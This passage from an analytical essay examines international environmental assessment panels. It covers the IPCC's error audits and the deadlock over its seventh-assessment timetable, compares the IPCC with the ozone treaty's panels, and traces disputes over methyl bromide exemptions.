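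None of the errors undermined the main conclusions about regional impacts. The most common problem was that authors had reached judgments from limited evidence, often local case studies, without explaining how. Such judgments may well be right, but outsiders have to take them on trust. Strengers and colleagues consider sufficient transparency necessary for an assessment to succeed, though they concede that it is hard to determine how much is sufficient.

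PBL examined only one part of one volume, and chose it because it contained known mistakes. Evidence about regional impacts is also harder to assess than most climate science, since much of it never appears in peer-reviewed journals. The whole assessment therefore probably had a lower error rate.

The second audit examined the IPCC's procedures. The UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to carry it out. In August 2010 its committee concluded that the IPCC's process had been successful overall, but that its management had not kept up with the growing task. Reviewers had questioned the glacier claim before publication, but the authors had not dealt properly with their comments. Authors had also expressed high confidence in some statements for which they had little evidence. The committee recommended giving review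 editors more authority, adopting a policy on conflicts of interest, and creating a small executive body that could act between meetings of governments.

The IPCC made many of these changes over the next two years. It adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors, gave authors new guidance on expressing uncertainty, and in 2011 set up an Executive Committee. It did not appoint the executive director the review had recommended.

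The errors were the most serious challenge to the IPCC's credibility so far. They damaged its reputation with the public, and Strengers and colleagues note that the errors all seemed to point towards alarmism. They did less damage among negotiators, who still acted on the IPCC's main findings. In Cancún in December 2010, eleven months after the news broke, the parties to the climate convention formally adopted the aim of keeping warming below 2°C and cited the 2007 assessment as documenting the need for deep cuts in emissions. The audits may have reassured them, or governments may never have relied on the chapters in question.

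### The seventh assessment and the 2028 stocktake

Governments agreed in January 2024 to publish the synthesis report of the IPCC's seventh assessment in 2029, but they still have not agreed when to publish the three working group volumes that come before it. Many want all three by 2028, when the parties to the Paris Agreement will complete their second global stocktake, which is meant to guide the next round of national targets.

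Governments have now failed to settle the timetable at six ordinary sessions in a row, most recently in Addis Ababa in October 2026. At that meeting they did at least narrow the choice to four options, which Bomzan lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026):

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
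| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under options 1 and 4, all three volumes would appear before the climate conference at the end of 2028. But Bomzan also reports that the technical phase of the stocktake, in which experts and officials review the evidence, ends that June. No option would have more than the physical science volume ready by then. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether ministers will have the other two volumes when they negotiate the final text.

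According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), many developed countries want the earlier dates, and so do the small island states and the least developed countries, so governments are not split neatly between rich and poor. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. They argue that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, make reviewing easier, and let more countries take part and coordinate their positions at home. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so finishing in 2028 would give them about three years. Some critics also object in principle to fitting scientific work around a political deadline.

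These are serious arguments, and small ministries do struggle to review thousands of pages. The arguments also suit governments that would prefer a stocktake without a new report on mitigation, and an outsider cannot easily tell the two motives apart. However, the least developed countries, which have the smallest ministries, want the faster schedule, and this counts against the argument about capacity.

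The dispute has spread to other business. At the March 2026 session in Bangkok, India complained that the Executive Committee had disregarded its proposals, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). The IPCC had created that committee after the 2010 review so that it could act faster, and some members now see it as a source of unfairness. Governments in Bangkok could not approve the minutes of their three previous meetings. Germany and France wanted a clearer record of who said what, while Saudi Arabia opposed counting how many countries supported each position.

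The argument extended to the budget, which has to assume a timetable. The Addis Ababa session ended without a budget for 2027, and in November scientists working on the reports warned of a funding crunch in an open letter (Berwyn, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*, 2026). Without a budget, the secretariat could not have paid for meetings of authors or governments, even with money it already had. At an online session that finished early on 4 December, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise" (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). They again put off a decision on the timetable, this time until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027 (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

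That is probably too late for the stocktake. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting, Skea had warned that all the reports could be ready in 2028 only if governments chose a timetable by the end of 2026. The ministers who conclude the stocktake will most likely have a new volume on physical science but only the 2022 volumes on impacts and mitigation. The IPCC would then have missed a date known years in advance, even though scientists had started work.

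### US participation

On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump directed US agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the IPCC and the UN climate convention, but not the Montreal Protocol.

A country cannot formally leave the IPCC, because any member of the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, but it can stop participating. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal describes how the US government had already begun to do so. In March 2025 it missed a session for the first time since the IPCC's founding, and that October it missed the next one. NASA ended its contract for the unit that supports the working group on mitigation. It also abolished the post of NASA chief scientist, held by Kate Calvin, who co-chairs that group. The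 government nominated no authors for the seventh assessment.

American scientists are still taking part. Other organizations nominated them, and 55 authors of the three main volumes work at US institutions. An alliance of US universities has been raising money for their travel, which the government used to cover. US funding for the IPCC itself is harder to replace. The United States has provided roughly $67 million, about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history. That is more than four times as much as the next largest direct contributor, the European Union. The United States gave nothing in 2025. Other countries made up the difference when the first Trump administration cut its contribution in 2017, but this time contributions in general have been falling.

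While the US government stays away, it has no say over the wording of the summaries. This might make approval slightly easier, but a future US negotiator could also truthfully say that the country never agreed to the summaries.

### The case for government ownership

Hughes gives the best argument for letting governments control so much of the IPCC's work despite this record. Working on the reports teaches officials the science. An official who must send comments on a draft has to read it, consult other ministries and form a national position. By the time the report appears, the government has some expertise in the subject and some "ownership" of the result. A panel of independent experts could publish sooner, but many governments would first see its findings in the negotiating room and might distrust them.

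The Glasgow and Dubai texts offer some support for this view. Once governments were willing to put a figure for emission cuts into a decision, they could use one that every IPCC member had already approved, without arguing over whose scientists to believe. At Katowice, four governments distanced themselves from a summary they had recently let through, which shows the limits of ownership. But they did not produce a rival assessment, and the approved figures were still available at Glasgow three years later.

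Ownership is also much less widely shared than the IPCC's membership of 195 countries suggests. Representatives of only 106 countries attended the Bangkok session. Before the online meeting in December, more than 30 African governments warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to join, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to join. The support units that run each working group have mostly been in developed countries, and Hughes finds that the host institutions' scientific outlook and networks have tended to dominate the reports as a result. If broad ownership is the reason for accepting delay, the IPCC needs to spend more on achieving it, even though it now has less money.

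The defence is more convincing for governments' power over the findings than for their power over the schedule. Reading drafts and agreeing on findings plausibly builds trust in the science, but it is much less clear what anyone learns from negotiating the publication date at six successive sessions. The ozone treaty keeps scheduling separate by setting a maximum interval between assessments, so no party has to be persuaded each time that one is due. The IPCC's governments could keep their line-by-line approval and commit to a fixed schedule, though under the present rules they would need consensus.

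## Comparative studies: better panels or an easier problem?

The IPCC might have had less direct influence than the ozone panels even if governments had given it the same rules and a fixed schedule, because climate change may be a harder problem. The history of a single negotiation involves only one panel and one problem, so it cannot separate the effect of the panel's rules and schedule from the effect of the problem's difficulty. Comparing several assessments might separate them better.

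### Eight assessments side by side

The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) tried this with eight assessment processes. A US government programme that coordinated climate research across 13 agencies wanted lessons for its own future reports, so the study committee chose assessments that had similar aims and that it could find enough information about.

Four of the eight assessments were the largest and best-known global ones: the ozone panels, the IPCC, the Global Biodiversity Assessment and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, which examined how environmental change affects the benefits people get from nature. Two more were the sponsoring agencies' own. The committee added an Arctic climate assessment, whose organizers had tried to learn from earlier efforts, and a German commission that brought scientists and politicians together. This was a sensible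 way to look for practical lessons, but it was unlikely to include small, forgotten assessments. The committee concluded that none of the eight was a failure.

The National Academies' *Introduction* explains that the committee judged the assessments by their salience, credibility and legitimacy, but defined credibility more narrowly than Cash and colleagues had. Under its definitions, scientific experts judge whether an assessment is credible, while users and other interested people judge whether it is legitimate. This reduces the overlap between the two terms, because chemists can find a report credible while ministers find it illegitimate. The committee relied on earlier research for the claim that these qualities make an assessment more influential, so its own findings cannot confirm that claim.

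The committee listed 11 elements of effective assessments, including a clear mandate, enough money for the task, a timetable that suits decision makers, and independent review overseen by a balanced panel of review editors. The most common weakness was a budget too small for the mandate. The list does not fully fit the committee's favourite example, since the ozone treaty's technology panel succeeded without independent review.

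The National Academies committee credited the ozone panels with substantial influence over several revisions of the treaty. The panels' leaders had unusual freedom to decide who took part and how, and they stayed close enough to governments to know which questions mattered. But the committee also thought the ozone panels had an easier task than most. Relatively few people and companies had a stake in the issue, and the decision makers were easy to identify, which made it easier to produce reports that all of them found relevant, sound and fair.

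The committee found that the IPCC had substantial influence over policy debates and was widely considered credible, a more positive assessment than the contrast with ozone might suggest. It thought the physical science group worked best, because scientists and policymakers agreed on its main questions. The other two groups had fewer good examples to follow. The committee also criticized poor coordination between the groups and the burden on researchers, and noted that regional decision makers got less from the reports than national governments did.

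People who built and studied the ozone panels contributed to these judgments. According to the National Research Council, the committee's 12 members included Edward Parson, whose account of the technology panel the committee largely shared. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, was also a member, as was Mack McFarland of DuPont, once a leading producer of CFCs. Stephen Andersen and Robert Watson, who had helped lead the ozone panels, were among those who gave the committee information. All of them knew the subject well, but the committee's praise for the technology panel should not count as separate confirmation of Parson's.

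### The Global Biodiversity Assessment

The Global Biodiversity Assessment is the clearest case of a report that scientists respected and governments did not use. UNEP ran the assessment and published it in 1995. The organizers followed the IPCC's procedures for selecting experts and allowed only peer-reviewed evidence. About 1,100 scientists and other experts helped write or review it, and researchers valued it as a comprehensive account of what they knew. The parties to the UN biodiversity convention never formally accepted it or made it part of their work.

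Governments had not asked for the assessment. They had opened the convention for signature in 1992 without a formal scientific assessment, and UNEP began this one afterwards to supply the missing foundation. The organizers did not involve the convention's negotiators. They sent out 2,000 copies of the finished report and 4,000 copies of a 56-page summary for policymakers. They did not put the results on the web, and a planned popular version never appeared.

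The assessment's content was also a problem. It included no policy analysis, and it covered biodiversity globally, although governments would carry out most of the convention at national or regional level. Property rights were a major concern for the parties, which made relations with an independent group of scientists tense. Experts in developing countries complained that the assessment had neglected issues such as Northern patents on basmati rice and neem tree products.

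The case shows that the respect of scientists is not enough. It is harder to tell which flaw did the most damage. The National Research Council, citing Watson, considered the lack of a mandate the most important. But the 1985 ozone science assessment also had no mandate from the parties to a treaty, and the committee considered that assessment essential to the 1987 agreement. One possible reason for the difference is that the ozone scientists reported while governments were still deciding whether to limit CFCs, whereas the biodiversity report reached governments that already had a treaty and their own ways of getting advice. A shortage of money may also have hurt the biodiversity report, since it limited meetings, support staff and publicity.

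### A science review for a technology question

In a 2002 article in Issues in Science and Technology, Parson blamed the IPCC's design for its limited influence on decisions about emissions. Parson praised the IPCC's work on atmospheric science but argued that governments were wrong to use the same format to assess ways of cutting emissions. The working group on mitigation recruited its authors mainly from universities, research institutes, governments and campaign groups, and very few experts from industry took part. It organized the authors around broad issues, and their drafts went through long rounds of scientific and government review.

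In steelmaking, for example, a team of academics could summarize the published estimates of how much energy steelmakers could save. Engineers from several competing steel companies could say which changes to a furnace work in practice, how they affect the steel's quality, and how soon other plants could adopt them. The ozone technology panel gave governments this kind of practical advice. Parson thought the IPCC had instead given them summaries of published estimates, and called its assessments of mitigation "broad, diffuse, and technically uneven".

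That verdict was largely Parson's. Five years later, the committee Parson sat on was more favorable, and described both the IPCC and the ozone panels as including effective assessments of possible responses. It still preferred the technology panel as a model for assessing technology.

Parson's argument also has a difficulty, which Parson partly acknowledged. Companies joined the technology panel mostly because they needed help to comply with the 1987 cuts. In 2002 most of the industrialized world put no price on greenhouse gas emissions, so companies had much less reason to lend their best engineers to the IPCC. If the IPCC had invited them anyway, they might have defended existing practice, as industry did in the 1979 ozone studies. The lack of industry experts may therefore have been as much a result of weak climate policy as a cause of it.

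Parson proposed starting small. Even a price of a few dollars per tonne of carbon would affect some businesses enough to interest them, and what they learned could make stricter limits easier to adopt. No single group of experts could assess every way of cutting emissions in useful detail, but separate groups could each assess a manageable part. Parson's candidates included steel and chemical plants, car engines, household appliances, carbon capture, and industrial gases such as HFCs. Parson left out solar cells and gas turbines because a more efficient design could give one company a decisive advantage, and its engineers would keep it secret.

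Parson did not expect the IPCC to change its rules to allow this. The new groups would probably have to work outside it, with some official standing but full control over their own reports.

### The case that ozone was easier

Reiner Grundmann, a sociologist of science, rejects the ozone treaty as a model for climate policy. In *Ozone and climate governance* (2018), he challenges two assumptions behind using it that way. One is that science drives policy, so better knowledge leads to better decisions. The other is that governments will act only once scientists speak with one voice through a single international assessment.

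In the ozone case, governments acted before scientists agreed. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. A 1977 US law allowed regulators to act on a "reasonable expectation" of harm, and the United States banned CFCs in most sprays based on a hypothesis and computer models, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. No model had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole, and by the time researchers could explain it, governments had agreed to halve CFCs. A panel of scientists did not report a consensus that ozone was declining globally until 1988, and Grundmann notes that even then they did not agree on the causes.

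Climate scientists had far more evidence. They had measured atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1958 and could compare those measurements with much longer temperature records. They also had the IPCC to express their consensus. Yet governments agreed on much weaker rules. In Grundmann's view, a scientific consensus is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for strong rules.

Other forces did more to bring about the ozone treaty. Grundmann, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, gives much of the credit to scientists who campaigned in public, especially Rowland. James Lovelock, a scientist who had opposed regulating CFCs, told Grundmann in an interview that without Rowland's efforts the public and politicians would probably never have taken the issue seriously. After the US spray ban, American producers complained that their European competitors had an unfair advantage, so they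 also had a commercial reason to support international limits. The founders of the IPCC concluded from the ozone experience that they needed one authoritative assessment. Grundmann thinks this was the wrong lesson and that the IPCC has achieved remarkably little politically.

The second part of the objection concerns the problems themselves. Grundmann borrows a distinction from Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two theorists of planning. A "tame" problem has an identifiable solution, and people can tell when they have found it, as in a chess puzzle that asks for checkmate in five moves. A "wicked" problem, such as crime, has no agreed test of success. Governments can manage it better or worse but never finish with it. Grundmann considers ozone depletion tame and climate change wicked, for reasons that include the following:

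| | Ozone depletion | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes it? | Five chemical companies in four countries dominated CFC production | Almost everyone, through energy, housing, industry, farming and transport |
| Can people eliminate the cause? | Yes, because CFCs come only from industry | Not entirely, because carbon dioxide is part of a natural cycle |
| What are the options? | Regulate the chemicals, or wait | At least a dozen, including nuclear power, carbon taxes and vegetarian diets, and some of them conflict |
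| What would it cost? | Little, because substitutes were becoming available cheaply | A great deal, with no general substitute for the activities that produce emissions |
| What counts as success? | Returning chlorine in the atmosphere to its earlier level | Disputed, with proposed limits for carbon dioxide from below 350 to 500 parts per million, compared with 280 before industrialization |

Grundmann concludes that people should stop talking loosely about "learning from Montreal". Even the best-designed panel could not settle a dispute between someone who wants nuclear power everywhere and someone who would rather cover the land with solar farms, because they disagree about more than the facts.

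Later events support part of this argument. Grundmann cites uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC's fifth assessment put it at 1.5–4.5°C. In 2021 the sixth assessment narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C, but disputes over who should cut emissions have continued much as before.

The point about consensus applies better to the first ozone limits than to the later ones. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve CFCs under great uncertainty. By the time they agreed in 1990 to end them, they had a firm explanation of the ozone hole and a report on how quickly industry could find substitutes. Grundmann's criticism also mainly concerns assessments of the atmosphere. Assessments of technology may matter more, and Grundmann describes the technology panel's information as part of what made a phase-out possible.

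### A decade of deadlock

The main reply to Grundmann is that ozone depletion did not look tame at the time. Parson points out that the Montreal Protocol followed ten years of deadlock, and denies that the success was due to "uniquely benign characteristics" of the issue. A reader of the pessimistic studies of 1979 might have classed ozone with climate change, as a problem in which the harmful substance was too useful to give up.

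Assessment produced some of the features that now make the ozone problem look easy. Engineers on the technology panel helped find and test the substitutes, which still looked expensive in 1989, and atmospheric scientists developed a measure of chlorine that gave governments a common way to judge success. Grundmann's table of differences would have been much harder to draw up before the panels began work.

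But the technology panel started in 1988, after governments had agreed on the first cuts, so it cannot have ended the deadlock. It can only help to explain how fast the parties moved afterwards. A ten-year delay is also compatible with ozone having been the easier problem. Five companies held up regulation for a decade, but one of the largest obstacles disappeared when DuPont stopped opposing international controls in 1986. No single company could have made a comparable difference to climate policy by changing its mind, and a panel of engineers could not have reduced the number of countries that burn coal.

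Parson accepts that the structural differences are large, and doubts that governments could simply ban greenhouse gases as they did CFCs. Grundmann suggests dividing climate change into smaller problems, such as cement, steel and electricity, some of which might be tame. The two agree on much of the practical advice. They disagree mainly about whether assessment by industry experts would achieve much once governments had divided the problem, and whether the separate efforts would together amount to an adequate response. Grundmann expects many disconnected activities that would be difficult to coordinate.

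### One report for two treaties

The technology panel and the IPCC once wrote a joint report on a part of the climate problem that Parson had recommended. Industry had replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals with HFCs and, in some uses, perfluorocarbons (PFCs), both of which warm the climate. Developing countries feared that one treaty would push them to adopt these chemicals and another would then make them switch again.

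The UNFCCC's *Relationship between efforts to protect the stratospheric ozone layer* (2002) contains a draft decision inviting the two bodies to produce a single report by early 2005. The parties to the climate convention considered it in October 2002, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol made a matching request a month later. The IPCC's *Proposals for Special Reports, Methodology Reports and Technical Papers* (2003) gives the reasons for a special report. A technical paper would have been incomplete because the technology was changing so quickly, and separate reports would have duplicated work. Waiting for the IPCC's next full assessment in 2007 would have been too late, since developing countries were already choosing replacements.

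The result combined the two bodies' methods. Under the terms of reference in the UNFCCC's *Relationship between efforts to protect the stratospheric ozone layer* (2003), each body supplied three members of the steering committee, and authors were to come from both communities. The IPCC had the final say. Its bureau received the list of proposed authors, and its member governments were to approve the summary and accept the full report. But the chapters in the IPCC's *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (2005) cover one use at a time, such as car air conditioning, medical aerosols or fire protection, as the technology panel usually did. For each use, authors were supposed to compare the alternatives by cost, safety, performance and total effect on the climate.

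Both groups of governments received the same report in 2005 and did different things with it:

- **The climate parties** thanked the authors and encouraged countries to use the information in their national strategies. The draft conclusions in the UNFCCC's *Special report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2005) also invited governments to send in their views by the following February. They proposed no limit on any chemical.
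- **The ozone parties** asked the technology panel for a supplement on what the findings meant for the ozone layer, including the cost of each measure per tonne of ozone-depleting chemicals. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/19*, they then ordered a workshop at which experts would list practical measures and their cost-effectiveness.

The ozone parties did not adopt new limits at once either. The supplement dealt largely with "banks", the chemicals still in old refrigerators, foams and other products. According to the UNFCCC's *Information on consideration by the Meeting of the Parties* (2006), the panel found that capturing them would do relatively little for the ozone layer. The panel added that reducing the use of HCFCs early in developing countries might be cheaper. The workshop took place in July 2006, and at their next meeting the parties asked for the study of HCFCs that preceded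 the faster phase-out of 2007. The joint report may therefore have contributed to that decision, although the climate argument probably mattered more.

The comparison is unusually close because the authors, findings and date were the same, and most governments belonged to both treaties. The quality of the report therefore cannot explain the different responses. A better explanation is what each treaty allowed its parties to do next. The ozone parties regulate chemicals one group at a time and have a standing panel to answer follow-up questions. The climate convention lets industrialized countries choose which greenhouse gases to cut, so its parties had no pending decision about a particular refrigerant for the report to inform. Because the report combined the methods of both bodies, however, the comparison cannot show whose methods were better.

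In 2016 the parties to the ozone treaty agreed to limit HFCs. Institutions designed to protect the ozone layer had taken on part of the climate problem, which is hard to reconcile with the view that climate policy has nothing to learn from Montreal. But HFCs resemble CFCs in most of the ways Grundmann considers important. Chemical companies make them for a limited number of uses, and engineers can look for a substitute in each. The treaty's success with HFCs is good evidence that its approach works for other problems of this kind, but much weaker evidence that it would work for coal.

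### What a handful of cases can establish

The National Academies' committee studied eight assessments and listed 11 elements of effective ones. With more possible causes than cases, nobody can calculate how much each element contributed. The same difficulty affects any comparison between the technology panel and the IPCC's mitigation group. The technology panel had industry experts, precise questions and control over its own text, but it also had an easier problem, with few producers, cheaper substitutes and companies that already faced regulation. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show how much the panel's design helped.

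The cases also influenced one another, so the eight assessments are not fully independent tests. The founders of the IPCC drew on the ozone experience, the biodiversity assessment borrowed IPCC procedures, and the Arctic organizers studied their predecessors.

A single case can still disprove a general rule. The biodiversity report is a counterexample to the idea that treaty parties will use any assessment that scientists respect, and the technology panel is one to the idea that only outside peer review can make a report credible. But these cases don't show how common such exceptions are.

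Comparisons are also fairer between assessments made at a similar stage. The National Academies' *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions* argues that what an assessment can achieve depends on the state of the science and the politics when it begins. When an issue is new, experts may only be able to show that it matters. They can help solve a technical problem only once decision makers agree that they share one. By this standard, the IPCC's first assessment is best compared with the 1985 ozone assessment, since each preceded a treaty by about two years. The gap between the technology panel and the IPCC's work on mitigation is much wider. Better panels and an easier problem both remain plausible explanations there, and telling them apart would require cases in which the same experts advised the same governments on easier and harder problems.

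## Differences within the ozone treaty

The ozone treaty's three panels report to the same governments, and the technology panel has assessed many different chemicals. Governments have acted on some of the panels' advice much more readily than on the rest.

### Why the effects reports mattered least

When the National Academies praised the ozone panels' influence on the treaty, they meant the science and technology panels. They considered the environmental effects panel's work important mainly for completeness, and found no evidence that the content of reports on environmental effects had ever influenced policy debates, either before the treaty or since.

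Salience is a plausible explanation. The effects panel might estimate, for example, how many extra cataracts a given loss of ozone would cause. Such an estimate helps people decide whether the ozone layer is worth protecting, but governments had largely settled that question in 1987. After that, they had to choose which chemicals to control and by when. A higher cataract estimate was a reason to act faster on every chemical, whereas the chlorine comparisons and feasibility estimates showed how the options differed.

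The science panel's influence seems to have declined for a similar reason. By 2007 the National Academies thought that the panel's reports had already achieved their main purpose and that each new one added little for the effort it took.

Credibility is a rival explanation, because the panels differed in more than their subjects. The effects panel copied the science panel's methods on a smaller scale and without its long experience. It had to cover fields with few experts in common, such as human health and agriculture, and some of the research was less mature.

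Knowledge about health effects did matter before the panel existed. In 1974 Molina and Rowland warned that losing even 10 per cent of the ozone layer could cause up to 80,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States. Andersen and colleagues describe this warning as part of the campaign against CFC sprays, at a time when people were still deciding whether there was a problem.

A possible counterexample comes from the early 1990s. In *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, the sociologist Brian Gareau (2010) reports that the treaty's experts warned of weakened immune systems and more infectious disease, and that governments took the warnings seriously enough to seek tighter limits. But scientists were reporting record ozone losses at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the health findings added.

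Effects research may matter more now. Some refrigerants break down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), whose toxicity scientists are still assessing. In November 2025, the parties heard that nearly a third of the gases they control also fall under broad definitions of PFAS, the large family that includes the so-called forever chemicals (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes the technology panel working with the other two panels on TFA.

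If TFA proves harmful, governments may have to reject some substitutes and keep others. The effects panel would then be helping them choose between chemicals, and the theory of salience predicts that governments would give the panel more attention. This would be a useful test of the theory because the panel and its audience would be the same as before.

### Methyl bromide and its producers

Farmers use the pesticide methyl bromide to fumigate soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The parties added it to the treaty in 1992. According to Gareau, eliminating it by 2001 would have reduced the expected excess of ozone-destroying chlorine by 13 per cent, more than any other measure still available.

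The technology panel set up a committee of 65 experts to assess the alternatives to methyl bromide. The committee included companies that made methyl bromide and had no plans to sell a replacement, whereas CFC producers had new chemicals to sell by the time they joined the panel. The methyl bromide producers and many users pressed the committee to conclude that there were no alternatives. In its 1994 report, the committee instead found that less than 10 per cent of use lacked alternatives, and the companies attacked it.

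The committee's members continued to disagree. In 1995 most of them thought developed countries could halve production by 2001, while a minority thought the feasible cut was either 100 per cent or only a few per cent. Two years later the committee reported that a 75 per cent cut was possible. Industry called this too optimistic and blamed political pressure from the United States, which then wanted an early phase-out. The committee replied before the assembled governments that companies were protecting the status quo instead of developing alternatives.

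In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would end most uses in 2005, after cuts of 25 per cent in 1999, 50 per cent in 2001 and 70 per cent in 2003. They did this even though new research had just lowered the estimated damage from each tonne by more than 40 per cent. At this stage the parties had agreed to a strict limit despite the committee's divisions, as they had in 1990 despite the experts' disagreement over halons.

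### How the exemptions worked

The 1997 agreement allowed exemptions for "critical" uses. Governments and observers expected these to be tiny, according to NRDC's *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*, a campaign group's account. For US growers, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Growers apply to the US environmental regulator by 15 September each year, as EPA's *Methyl Bromide* explains.
2. The US government decides which applications meet the criteria and sends a combined request to the treaty's secretariat. It sent the request for 2009 in December 2006.
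3. The technology panel's methyl bromide committee reviews the request and recommends what the parties should allow.
4. The parties decide at their annual meeting.

To qualify, a government must show that growers have no technically and economically feasible alternative and that going without methyl bromide would cause a "significant market disruption". It must also show that it is trying to reduce use and emissions, that it has a research programme on alternatives, and that existing stocks are insufficient.

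The requests for 2005, the first year of the phase-out, were far larger than expected. When the parties met in Nairobi in November 2003, they would not approve the US request. A US delegate warned that refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported international agreements. Gareau calls this a threat to leave the treaty, though the delegate does not mention leaving in the quoted words.

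The parties held a special meeting in March 2004 to resolve the dispute. By then, 16 countries had asked for about 14,000 tons in total, including 9,500 for the United States, according to the campaign group Pesticide Action Network. The group pointed out that the US request was large enough to raise methyl bromide use in the year it was due to end. According to Gareau, the parties eventually allowed the United States almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005. The two US figures evidently come from different counts, but they suggest that the country received most or all of what it wanted.

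US companies also had large stocks. An archived version of EPA's *Methyl Bromide* lists 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004, more than the entire US exemption for 2005. At the end of 2006 the companies still held 7,941 tonnes, while the exemption for 2007 was a little over 5,000 tonnes. Some of the stock may have belonged to companies that did not supply the exempted growers. Still, these figures make it hard to believe that the parties applied the condition about stocks strictly.

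Exemptions then shrank each year. The United States requested 19.5 per cent of its 1991 use for 2009 (*2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*) and 15.7 per cent for 2010 (*2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*). Other countries had cut their use faster, so by 2009 the United States accounted for more than 90 per cent of all exemptions. By 2016 its only exempted users were Californian strawberry growers and producers of dry-cured pork, and in 2017 it had no exemptions. A few countries continued to apply, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel was still reviewing requests in its *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

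### Strawberries and market disruption

California strawberry growers feared losing sales to foreign competitors. In 2003 China overtook the United States as the largest supplier of frozen strawberries to Japan. Chinese growers used very little methyl bromide, so their success could not have depended on it. Gareau thinks land and labour costs mattered more to the competition than the pesticide did.

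The US government backed its requests with work by economists at the University of California, Davis, which the California Strawberry Commission helped fund. These economists found that restricting methyl bromide would hurt some growers and let competing regions take market share. Other economists, in studies that the methyl bromide committee supported, found that a phase-out would benefit society as a whole and that growers would bear only a fraction of the initial costs.

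Their disagreement was partly about who would pay. Suppose switching to another fumigant costs every grower in a market an extra $1,000 per hectare. The price of strawberries will rise, and shoppers will pay part of the cost. But if foreign growers don't face the same cost, shoppers can buy imported strawberries instead, and local growers will lose more. Local growers' losses therefore depend on how much prices rise and how readily buyers switch. Whether those losses count as "market disruption" depends on whether the term means harm to the market or to particular growers.

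### Gareau's criticism and the panel's defence

Gareau argues that the rules changed in favour of individual producers. The main differences from the treatment of CFCs were as follows:

| | CFCs | Methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|
| What could producers sell instead? | New refrigerants and other substitutes | Nothing |
| When did producers join the experts? | In 1990, after the first assessment | From the start |
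| What test did an exemption have to meet? | The use is critical for health, safety or the functioning of society | Going without would significantly disrupt a market |
| Who decided whether it met the test? | The parties | For market disruption, the government making the request |

On this view, the treaty worked well for CFCs because the phase-out was profitable for the most powerful companies and countries. When the phase-out of methyl bromide threatened US farm exports, the United States used studies of particular growing areas to override the committee's general findings. In 1998 the committee had reported alternatives for 95 per cent of methyl bromide uses and found no crop that needed it. In 2003 the committee reported that alternatives were viable for all uses on strawberries and tomatoes.

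Those findings are also the panel's best defence. The committee told governments that alternatives existed, despite pressure from the companies among its members, and governments granted the exemptions anyway. The technology panel had recognized the problem of bias early, and in the mid-1990s had proposed a smaller committee and a review of whether the members' companies sold alternatives. It aimed to restore the competing commercial interests that had made mutual checking work for CFCs.

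The defence is incomplete, because the committee was less united than its reports suggest. Gareau notes that some members thought alternatives existed almost everywhere, while others thought there were none for strawberries. A general finding about alternatives does not settle how much methyl bromide a particular region needs, since soils, pests and local pesticide rules differ. Andersen and colleagues, who are insiders, admit that the foam and refrigeration committees were sometimes biased towards particular technologies, but they leave the methyl bromide dispute out of their list of the treaty's shortcomings.

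Comparing countries also weakens the idea that the panel's advice was the main problem. All the parties received the same reports, but growers in Europe and Australia quickly gave up most of their methyl bromide, according to NRDC, while the United States asked for thousands of tonnes. The difference must come largely from what governments and growers wanted, or from local farming conditions.

At a special meeting in 2004, the parties changed the exemption process by asking countries that wanted further exemptions to submit a national strategy for ending these uses. In the US strategy, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviewed the remaining uses and described the strengths and limitations of the main alternatives. This made exemption requests easier to scrutinize, but it did not oblige the government to end the uses by any particular date. Growers still changed their practices gradually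 as their allowances fell, and *Moving away from methyl bromide* (2012) examines this change for Californian strawberries.

### Why companies and governments turned against the panel

Some participants in the methyl bromide assessment had a great deal to lose from a particular finding, so it lacked one of the conditions that Parson considered important for the technology panel's success. Jonathan Banks, who co-chaired the methyl bromide committee, observed that the chemical's producers made no alternatives and therefore had "no business interest" in them. Leaders of the process told Parson that they met the kind of obstruction over methyl bromide that they had expected from CFC producers in 1989 but had never experienced once those producers joined.

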